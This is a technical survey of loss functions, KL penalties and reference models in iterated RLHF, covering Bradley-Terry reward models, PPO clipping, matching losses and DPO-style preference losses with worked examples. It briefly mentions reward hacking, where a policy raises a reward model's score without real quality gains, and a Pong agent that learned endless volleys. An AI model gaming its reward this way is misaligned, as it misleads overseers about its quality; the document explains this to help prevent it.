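# Loss functions and reference models in iterated RLHF: alternatives to KL penalties and squared error

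## The iterated RLHF loop and its default losses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a formula for one. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In iterated RLHF, developers repeat this cycle, each time collecting new comparisons on answers from the latest version of the model.

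The training uses losses, which measure how badly a model fits the labels or scores in its data, and a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from an earlier model. The usual choices are the logistic loss for comparisons, squared error for numerical scores, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence for the penalty. Researchers have proposed alternatives to all three.

### One round of the loop

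The policy, written π, is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It usually starts as the SFT model, which developers make by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers. The SFT model usually also serves as the reference model, or anchor, which the penalty keeps the policy close to. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, present the loop as an algorithm, one round of which goes as follows.

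1. The policy from the previous round produces two responses to each prompt.
2. A labeller picks the better response. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one together form a preference pair.
3. Developers train a reward model on the pairs, so that it gives each response a score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy to raise the score minus the penalty.
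5. The new policy goes back to step 1.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. Each round used 6,000 steps of PPO and preferences on 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided these preferences in place of human labellers.

The algorithm doesn't specify how to use data and models from earlier rounds. By the third round, a developer has three sets of preference pairs, three reward models and several past policies. The developer can train the newest reward model on the latest pairs or on all of them, average the reward models or keep only the last, and restart the policy from the SFT model or continue from the previous round's policy.

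### Why developers repeat it

A reward model gives trustworthy scores only for responses like those in its training data. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the starting policy produces mostly low-reward responses, so the reward model becomes accurate on those. Training then moves the policy far from its starting point, towards better responses for which the reward model has little data. Citing a plot from Anthropic's 2022 work, the paper puts the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial one above $e^{25}$, or roughly 70 billion.

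The problem appeared before anyone applied the method to language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, with acting, labelling and reward fitting running in parallel. When the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, resulting in endless volleys.

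Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the approach to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Fresh labels made no difference when the task was to continue a story in a given style, but they seemed to help with summaries. In the paper's table of results, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh labels in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Collecting labels continuously also made the software hard to debug and the label quality hard to control. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended working in batches, as in the loop above: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, and start again.

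Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the iterated RLHF loop about once a week. Each time, they added a new batch of comparisons to the old data and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Their first test favoured the iterated model, but that model also had about 20% more data and better training settings. They then ran a controlled experiment, on helpfulness only, with two runs that each used about 44,000 comparisons. The first run's comparisons all came from early models. The second run's came in equal thirds from early models, models that picked the best of several samples, and policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second run's policy, which is good evidence that the source of the data matters apart from its quantity.

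### From comparisons to scores

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $a$ to response $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score. Chess ratings work the same way: Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo points, where the gap between two players predicts who wins. A gap of 1 in reward means a 73% chance of preference, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

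Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood gives the logistic loss. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1 point above another. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller prefers the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they prefer the other. The loss never reaches zero, so even a correctly ordered pair keeps pushing the two scores apart, though more weakly as the gap grows. This causes trouble when labellers make mistakes at a constant rate, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

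The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every response's score for a prompt changes no prediction, so developers have to fix the zero point themselves. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. Bai and colleagues admit that, beyond precedent and simplicity, there is "no good reason" to pass the score straight to the reinforcement learning step. They suspect that punishing bad responses more heavily might work better.

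For numerical scores, the default loss is squared error, the squared difference between the predicted and observed scores. Christiano and colleagues tested it by fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each clip. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where they reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. Results from robotics and games are weak evidence about language models, but these show that squared error is sensitive to the scale of the scores.

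### The penalised objective and its solution

In step 4 the policy maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The notation omits the prompt for brevity. The second sum is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm in that sum is the log-ratio. In practice the training code samples a response, takes its score, and subtracts β times its log-ratio.

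This objective has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put that into the objective, and the reference terms cancel:

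$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

Take a prompt with three possible responses, and set β to 1.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
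| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| exp(reward/β) | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 0.5 | 1.087 | 0.739 |
| Optimal policy (previous row ÷ 2.326) | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |

C has the highest reward, but B ends up the most likely because the reference model gave B four times the probability of C. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 1.10, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.26 leaves 0.84. A policy that always produced C would get a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log 10, about 2.30, for a total of −0.30, which is worse than the reference model's 0.6.

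With β at 10, the policy barely moves, to 0.470, 0.415 and 0.115. With β at 0.1, C gets 99.98% of the probability. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless we know the scale of the reward model. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by $Z$, so it does no harm here that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't set a zero point for rewards.

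Any response with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability under $\pi^*$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes this as a proof that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. The guarantee is weak, because at β = 0.1 response A keeps a probability of only about one in a hundred million and would almost never be sampled.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. PPO only moves the policy towards the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward, and found that PPO was still significantly short of it after 2 million training samples, though longer training mostly closed the gap. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the same formula for the reward, which lets it train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward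 model.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty above is the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages the log-ratio over the policy's responses. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses instead. Some papers call the standard penalty "forward", so it is safer to check the formula.

Reverse KL penalizes the policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but adds no penalty for a response that the policy has stopped producing. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability for any response that the reference model produces approaches zero. People therefore call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering.

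*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimal policy under each penalty. With forward KL, setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi(y) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example the two penalties lead to these policies:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
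| Forward KL | 1 | 0.225 | 0.327 | 0.448 |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.936 |

At β = 0.1, as expected, forward KL keeps some probability on A and B, while reverse KL removes nearly all of it. At β = 1, however, forward KL moves more probability to C than reverse KL does. Forward KL penalizes the policy for dropping responses that the reference model already produces, but only mildly for adding probability to rare ones. This is a drawback if the concern is strange responses with undeservedly high scores.

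*TMPO* also uses Pinsker's inequality to claim a numerical diversity guarantee for forward KL. If the divergence is below δ, no probability differs by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. But a small reverse KL gives the same bound, because the inequality holds in both directions. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematical reasoning with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, and reverse KL did better. According to the paper, forward KL probably kept the outputs more random than is useful for mathematics. That explanation may not apply to open-ended writing.

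### Total drift and the size of one update

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons developers keep the policy close to another model. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from its starting model over the whole of training. This preserves that model's knowledge and guards against reward hacking, where the reward model's score rises but real quality does not. PPO's clipping limits how far the policy moves in a single update, which keeps training stable.

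Clipping works on the ratio $\rho$ between the probability of a token under the new policy and under the policy that generated the sample. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. They suggest ε = 0.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.12. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but it does not forbid it. And because of the minimum, a change that makes the objective worse still counts in full.

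The comparison policy moves forward after every update, so clipping doesn't limit the total distance the policy can move. In the example, ten updates that each raise the probability of C by 20% multiply it by about 6, from 0.10 to 0.62, without any update exceeding the limit.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best KL penalty towards the previous policy averaged 0.74. With no limit on the update, the average was −0.39, though it was negative only because of one task. This suggests that, at least in robotics, limiting the update matters a great deal, and more than the choice of method.

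It is less clear that the penalty on total drift is needed. Ziegler and colleagues relied heavily on it to keep the outputs varied, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid, and to keep stories coherent while labellers judged only their style. They also found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KLs, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a target KL. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, set the coefficient to 0.001. Their KL usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, and they wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

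The two limits can also conflict. He et al. point out that the policy has to stay near both the starting model and its own latest version, and the overlap between those regions shrinks as training goes on. A very good policy may lie outside that overlap.

Setting up the loop requires choosing a loss for fitting the labels or scores, a penalty on distance from a reference model, the reference model itself, and the stage at which to apply the penalty. By default, the loss is logistic or squared error, the penalty is reverse KL, the reference model is the SFT model, and the penalty is applied at the policy update.

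## Matching losses and the link functions that define them

A single construction, the matching loss, produces squared error, the logistic loss and one direction of KL divergence. It starts from a link function $h$, an increasing function of a score. The slope of the link sets how heavily the loss penalises errors near each score. A developer who cares most about telling good responses apart can therefore pick a link that is steep at high scores.

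### From a link to a loss

Suppose a response has an observed score $s$, perhaps from a labeller or a larger reward model, and the model in training predicts $\hat{s}$. The matching loss for the link $h$ is

$$L(\hat{s}, s) = \int_s^{\hat{s}} \big(h(z) - h(s)\big)\,dz.$$

On a graph of the link, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height $h(s)$, measured from the observed score to the predicted one. The area counts as positive whether the prediction is too high or too low. Differentiating with respect to the prediction gives

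$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{s}} = h(\hat{s}) - h(s),$$

the link at the predicted score minus the link at the observed score.

Let $H$ be an integral of the link, so that $H' = h$. The loss then becomes

$$L(\hat{s}, s) = H(\hat{s}) - H(s) - (\hat{s} - s)\,h(s).$$

$H$ is convex because its slope $h$ increases, and a convex curve never falls below its tangents. The formula gives the gap at $\hat{s}$ between the curve and its tangent at $s$. That gap is the Bregman divergence of $H$, so every matching loss is a Bregman divergence.

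The second derivative of the loss is $h'(\hat{s})$, which is never negative, so the loss is convex in the predicted score. For a small error δ, the loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}h'(s)\,\delta^2$, or half the squared error times the slope of the link. For a large error, the loss depends on the slope at every score between the observed and predicted ones.

### Three familiar cases

With the identity link, $h(z) = z$, the integral is $H(z) = z^2/2$ and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{s}-s)^2$. This is half the squared error, and the factor of one half does not change the optimum.

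With the sigmoid link, $H(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ and the matching loss has gradient $\sigma(\hat{s}) - \sigma(s)$. The logistic loss for a target probability $p$ is $\log(1+e^{\hat{s}}) - p\,\hat{s}$, with gradient $\sigma(\hat{s}) - p$. The gradients are equal when $p = \sigma(s)$, so the losses then differ only by a constant. For a preference pair, $\hat{s}$ is the difference between the two responses' scores and the target is $p = 1$, which $\sigma(\hat{s})$ does not reach at any finite $\hat{s}$.

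The softmax link takes $K$ scores at once and turns them into probabilities, $h_k(z) = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Here $H(z) = \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Write $p$ for the softmax of the observed scores and $\hat{p}$ for the softmax of the predicted ones. Since $\log p_k = s_k - H(s)$, and likewise for the prediction, the Bregman formula becomes

$$L(\hat{s}, s) = H(\hat{s}) - H(s) - \sum_k (\hat{s}_k - s_k)\,p_k = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\hat{p}_k} = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}).$$

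Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Relative Loss Bounds for Multidimensional Regression Problems*, published this result in 1997.

The direction of the KL matters. If the reference model supplies the observed logits (the scores that go into the softmax) and the policy supplies the predicted ones, the matching loss is the forward KL. The usual RLHF penalty is the reverse KL. That is a Bregman divergence too, because negative entropy generates KL, as *LocoProp* (2021) sets out, but it isn't convex in the policy's logits. Take two responses to which the reference model gives equal probability:

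| Gap between the policy's two logits | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.81 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 4.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL keeps growing by about half a point for each further point of gap, while reverse KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693. Choosing another link function can therefore replace squared error or forward KL, but it does not directly replace the standard reverse KL penalty. Two common estimators of that penalty are, however, matching losses on the log-ratio.

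The defaults are also less independent than they seem. *DPO Unchained* (2025) points out that the sigmoid, the logistic loss and the KL divergence in direct preference optimization (DPO) all derive from the log loss. The sigmoid is the inverse of the log loss's canonical link (the link function that matches a given loss), and the KL divergence is the log loss's Bregman divergence.

### Where the idea came from

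Matching losses were a solution to a training problem in very small networks. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth studied one artificial neuron, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a link function. If the link is a sigmoid and the loss is squared error on the neuron's output, training can get stuck in a local minimum. With $n$ examples and $d$ inputs, there can be $\lfloor n/d \rfloor^d$ of these minima. They plotted a case with 10 examples, 2 inputs and 25 minima.

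Pairing squared error with a sigmoid also produces flat regions. Suppose the desired output is 0 and the weighted sum is 10. The sigmoid gives 0.99995, which is about as wrong as possible, yet the gradient of the squared error with respect to the sum is only about 0.00009. The matching loss has a gradient of almost 1 there. It is also convex in the weights of a single neuron, so it has no spurious local minima.

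These counterexamples need data that no choice of weights fits exactly. Auer and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, if an exact fit exists, every minimum is an exact fit. They leave open whether natural data ever produces exponentially many minima.

Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, used the same definition that year to bound the total loss of gradient descent. On any sequence of examples, that loss is at most twice the loss of the best fixed weights, plus a term proportional to the link's maximum slope. The maximum slope is 1 for the identity and ¼ for the sigmoid. An exponential link's slope is unbounded, so the result covers it only if the scores stay within a limited range.

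Only part of this carries over to language models. Helmbold and colleagues thought it unlikely that their bounds would extend to networks with several layers. A reward model's score is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so a loss that is convex in the score is not convex in the weights. *LocoProp* restores some convexity by giving each layer its own matching loss, but that changes how the whole network trains. The point about flat regions carries over better, because it concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the score, whatever network produces that score.

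### Links that favour some scores

In the 1995 formulation, the link was already set as part of the neuron, and the loss had to match it. A 2025 proposal lets the designer choose the link. The designer decides which scores matter, makes the link steep around them, and integrates it to get the loss. Losses built this way are called selective matching losses. The main options for a single score are listed below.

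- A sigmoid link is steepest at 0. Shifting it right moves the emphasis to higher scores, and shifting it left moves it to lower ones.
- An exponential link, $h(z) = e^z$, gets steeper as the score rises. Its mirror image, $-e^{-z}$, emphasises low scores.
- A hyperbolic sine link, $\sinh(z) = (e^z - e^{-z})/2$, is steep at both extremes and shallowest at 0.

A link can also be flat over a range of scores, so that the loss does not distinguish between them. This helps if every response below some threshold is equally useless.

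For the exponential link, overestimating a score $s$ by 1 costs $e^s(e-2)$. The table compares this with the other links.

| Observed → predicted | Identity (half squared error) | Sigmoid | Exponential | Sinh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 → −2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.7 |
| 0 → 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 3 → 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| −3 → 3 | 18 | 2.7 | 19.7 | 60.1 |
| 3 → −3 | 18 | 2.7 | 100.5 | 60.1 |

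Losses are comparable only within a column, because multiplying a link by a constant multiplies its loss by the same constant. Under squared error, an overestimate of 1 gives a loss of 0.5 at every score. Under the exponential link, it gives a loss of 0.72 at score 0 and 14.4 at score 3. Shifting the sigmoid right by 3 would raise the loss for predicting 4 when the score is 3 to 0.12, and lower the loss for predicting 1 when the score is 0 to 0.03.

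The last two rows show why weighting the examples doesn't reproduce the exponential link's loss. Suppose we keep squared error and weight each example by $e^s$, the slope of the exponential link at the observed score $s$. Small errors then give about the same loss as under the exponential link. But if the model predicts 3 for a response whose observed score is −3, the weighted loss is only 0.9, compared with 19.7 under the exponential link. The low observed score gives the example a small weight, even though the model has rated a bad response as good. This error matters most in RLHF because optimization will push the policy toward those responses.

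Weighting by the predicted score is worse because the loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{\hat{s}}(\hat{s}-s)^2$, then falls towards zero as the prediction goes to minus infinity. For an observed score of 3, gradient descent from any prediction below 1 lowers the prediction further.

The exponential link can produce very large gradients, though. If the observed score is 3 and the prediction is 6, the gradient is $e^6 - e^3$, or about 383, compared with 3 for the identity link. A few errors like that could dominate a batch. Squared error is already sensitive to the scale of the scores, and an exponential link would be much more sensitive. A developer could limit the range of the scores or use a shifted sigmoid, whose gradient can't exceed 1 but which loses the emphasis on very high scores.

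### What happens when scores are noisy

If a model can fit every observed score exactly, all strictly increasing links lead to the same predictions. When it can't, often because different labellers give the same response different scores, the predictions depend on the link.

Suppose the observed scores for one response are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the model must give a single prediction. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

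$$h(\hat{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(s_i), \qquad \hat{s} = h^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h(s_i)\right).$$

This property is called properness. The model learns the right average of the link, which is not usually the link of the average score. For labels of 0 and 1 under the logistic loss, it means that the predicted probability equals the share of labellers who chose the response, as one would want. For numerical scores, the answer depends on the link. If half the labellers give a response 0 and half give it 3, the best predictions are:

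| Link | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| Identity | 1.50 |
| Sigmoid | 0.98 |
| Exponential | 2.36 |
| Sinh | 2.31 |
| $-e^{-z}$ | 0.64 |

If every labeller scores a second response at 2, that response has a higher average score than this one, but the exponential link ranks the second response lower.

The distortion grows with the noise. If a response deserves a score of 1 and labellers err by 1 point in either direction equally often, the exponential link gives 1.43. If they err by 2 points, it gives 2.33. With normally distributed errors, the prediction is too high by half the variance of the errors.

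Developers sometimes want predictions above the mean. If a model can't distinguish one item with a score of 1 from eighteen with scores of 0.05, the mean is 0.1, but the link $e^{5z}$ gives 0.44, which helps keep the rare valuable item from being ranked too low. That makes sense for a search engine if the low scores are unimportant. In RLHF it looks risky, because the reward model would overrate responses on which labellers disagree, and the policy would then learn to produce more of them.

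The link $-e^{-z}$ makes the prediction cautious, since a few very low ratings pull it down. The reward model would then already include the heavier penalty for bad responses that Bai and colleagues had in mind for the reinforcement learning step.

### Several scores at once

A developer often has scores for several responses to the same prompt and wants the model to rank them correctly, especially at the top. The softmax link has two weaknesses for this task, although it seems a natural choice.

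First, the loss is nearly flat once one response scores well above the others. For observed scores of 3, 0 and −3, the softmax probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. If the model predicts 4 instead of 3 for the best response, the loss is only 0.018, because the probability was already close to 1.

Second, softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. If two responses have scores of 3 and 2, predicting them in the wrong order gives a loss of 0.46, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. The loss therefore can't penalise a mix-up between two excellent responses more than one between two mediocre responses with the same gap. Shifting the link, which works for the sigmoid, has no effect on softmax because the shift cancels.

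Applying an exponential link to each response separately would emphasise high scores without accounting for rank within the group. An error on a response with a score of 3 would produce the same loss whether that response was the best in the group or the tenth best.

Composite softmax combines the two kinds of emphasis. It applies a function $Q$ to each score before the softmax. With $q = Q'$, the probabilities and the link are

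$$p_k(z) = \frac{e^{Q(z_k)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(z_j)}}, \qquad h_k(z) = q(z_k)\,p_k(z).$$

The factor $q$ depends on the score itself, and $p_k$ on how the score compares with the others. A linear $Q$ gives ordinary softmax again, apart from scale. If $Q$ is convex, so is the loss. With $Q(z) = e^z$, the costs are:

| Error | Softmax | Separate exponential links | Composite softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 3, 0, −3: best predicted as 4 | 0.018 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
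| Scores 3, 0, −3: middle predicted as 1 | 0.031 | 0.72 | below 0.0001 |
| Scores 1, 0: predicted in reverse | 0.46 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Scores 3, 2: predicted in reverse | 0.46 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

Composite softmax now penalises the swap of 3 and 2 about nine times as heavily as the swap of 1 and 0. This choice of $Q$ is extreme, however, because an error on the middle response adds almost nothing to the loss as long as that response stays well below the top one. The model therefore learns little about anything except the top response. A milder option is $Q(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, which amounts to adding 1 to each exponential in ordinary softmax.

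Some choices of $q$ have the opposite of their intended effect because the effects of $q$ and $p_k$ oppose each other. For example, a hyperbolic tangent shifted to the right emphasises high scores when used as a link for single scores, but makes the composite softmax favour low scores when used as $q$. No composite softmax emphasises scores near zero; doing so requires a separate sigmoid link for each response.

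Putting the new probabilities into ordinary cross-entropy code also doesn't produce a selective loss, and the resulting loss may not be convex. Its gradient is $q(\hat{s}_k)\big(p_k(\hat{s}) - p_k(s)\big)$, which evaluates $q$ at the predicted score in both terms. The correct gradient is $q(\hat{s}_k)\,p_k(\hat{s}) - q(s_k)\,p_k(s)$.

A composite softmax loss, used in place of forward KL between a policy and its reference model, could also give different penalties to two models that behave identically. Adding the same constant to all of a language model's logits doesn't change its probabilities or the KL, but it does change the composite softmax loss, as the last two rows of the table show. The developer can avoid this by first fixing the constant, for instance by using log-probabilities as the scores.

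### What has been tested

The 2025 proposal lists among its applications language model alignment, search ranking and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's scores. It reports no RLHF experiment in the main text or the appendices, and relies instead on proofs, plots of the losses and small synthetic problems.

The most informative of these problems uses a linear model with two inputs. One input determines the low scores, from −10 to −1, and the other determines the high scores, from 6 to 10. A linear model can't fit both groups. With a sigmoid link shifted right, it predicts the high scores accurately and gets the low ones wrong, and shifting the link left does the opposite. With an unshifted sigmoid, the group with more examples has more influence. This confirms that the link controls where a model is accurate when it can't fit all the data. It doesn't show that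 a large reward model has the same limitation, or that accuracy on high scores would lead to a better policy.

The closest experiments with language models come from Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, who generalise DPO with a family of Bregman divergences. Their losses compare two ratios. $R_{\text{data}}$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the rejected response, divided by the probability that they prefer the chosen one. $R_\theta$ is the policy's version of it, $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is β times the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. One convex function gives back DPO. Another, $R\log R - R$, gives

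$$R_\theta - R_{\text{data}} - R_{\text{data}}\,(\log R_\theta - \log R_{\text{data}}),$$

which is exactly the matching loss for an exponential link, with $\log R_\theta$ as the predicted score and $\log R_{\text{data}}$ as the observed one. The two families therefore overlap, although Kim and colleagues did not set out to emphasise particular scores.

The paper proves that every loss in its family has the same optimal policy if the model is flexible enough. In practice, the losses weight examples differently during training and produce different results. In dialogue experiments with Pythia 2.8B, versions of the method improved on DPO in both response quality, as judged by GPT-4, and response variety. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method had a length-corrected win rate of 55.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark.

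The best balance of quality and variety came from a different member of the family, which has an extra parameter for gradient size. These results are a reason to try other Bregman divergences, but not evidence for the exponential link in particular. Kim and colleagues also train the policy directly on preference pairs, so their experiments don't test what happens when a policy optimises the scores of a reward model trained with a selective loss.

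## Losses for fitting preference labels

In iterated RLHF, a loss on preference pairs trains a reward model, and a similar loss can train the policy directly. The choice of loss determines how far training pushes apart the two responses in a pair, and so how far the policy moves from its reference model.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the optimal policy under the KL penalty, for which the reward equals β times the log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z$ cancels, and nobody has to compute $Z$. What remains is β times the margin,

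$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

which is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With βρ in place of the reward difference, the logistic loss becomes the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho)$.

The three-response example from the first section confirms this. There, β was 1 and response C's reward was 2 higher than A's. The margin between them under the optimal policy is $\log(0.318/0.1) - \log(0.215/0.5)$, which is also 2.

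For each preference pair, the developer computes the probability of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. Training needs no new samples. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin $\rho$ starts at 0 and the loss at log 2, or about 0.69. Each step then raises the margin, and the gradient, which has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, shrinks as the margin grows.

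### Other losses on the same margin

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat reward modelling as the classification problem of predicting which of two responses the labeller prefers. Any of the many losses statisticians use for such problems can replace the logistic loss. The general form, GPO, averages $f(\beta\rho)$ over the preference pairs, where $f$ is the chosen loss. The only further condition is that $f$ slopes downwards at zero, so that training begins by raising the margin $\rho$.

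Logistic loss gives DPO, squared loss gives identity preference optimization (IPO), and hinge loss gives sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The last three losses in the table below had no counterpart in preference training when the paper appeared. The table gives the margin that minimises each loss at β = 0.1, depending on how often labellers prefer the better response.

| Loss | $f(u)$, where $u = \beta\rho$ | Method | Wins 100% | Wins 70% | Wins 55% |
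|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | DPO | infinite | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Squared, usual form | $(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | IPO | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Squared, GPO form | $(u-1)^2$ | IPO | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-u)$ | SLiC | 10 or more | 10 | 10 |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-u)^2$ | – | 10 or more | 4 | 1 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | – | infinite | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | – | infinite | 8.5 | 2.0 |

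DPO's loss is minimized when the predicted preference probability $\sigma(\beta\rho)$ equals the true win rate $p$, so the optimal margin is $\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 8.5. In Kim and colleagues' formulation, the policy's odds between the two responses are the reference model's odds times $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$, which here is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. If the reference model produced the two responses equally often, the policy would produce the winner in 99.98% of the cases where it produced either one, although 30% of labellers preferred the other.

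IPO uses a squared error to fit the margin $\rho$, the log of the policy's odds of choosing one response over the other, divided by the reference model's odds. The target margin is $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If 70% of labels favour the first response, the target is 5 for those labels and $-5$ for the other 30%, so the average loss is $0.7(\rho-5)^2 + 0.3(\rho+5)^2$. The loss is smallest at $\rho = 2$, which multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the reference model chose each response equally often, the policy would choose the majority's preferred response 88% of the time.

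The same β therefore has different effects in the two losses. Setting DPO's β to 0.42 would match IPO's optimal margin at a 70% win rate, and nearly match it at 55%. But at 99% the margin would be 10.8 for DPO and 4.9 for IPO, so no single conversion works for all pairs. The IPO loss itself is written in two ways. Viano and colleagues, whose work on ratings appears below, use the usual form, while Tang and colleagues use $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, which doubles the margin for a given β.

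Comparing losses at one value of β therefore partly compares penalty strengths. Tang and colleagues varied β and the length of training in a simulated setting modelled on earlier work on overoptimisation. Performance rose and then fell under every loss, and the trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model were similar, but the best β differed between losses. The losses also performed similarly on a summarisation task once β was tuned. This suggests that a developer should tune β before switching losses.

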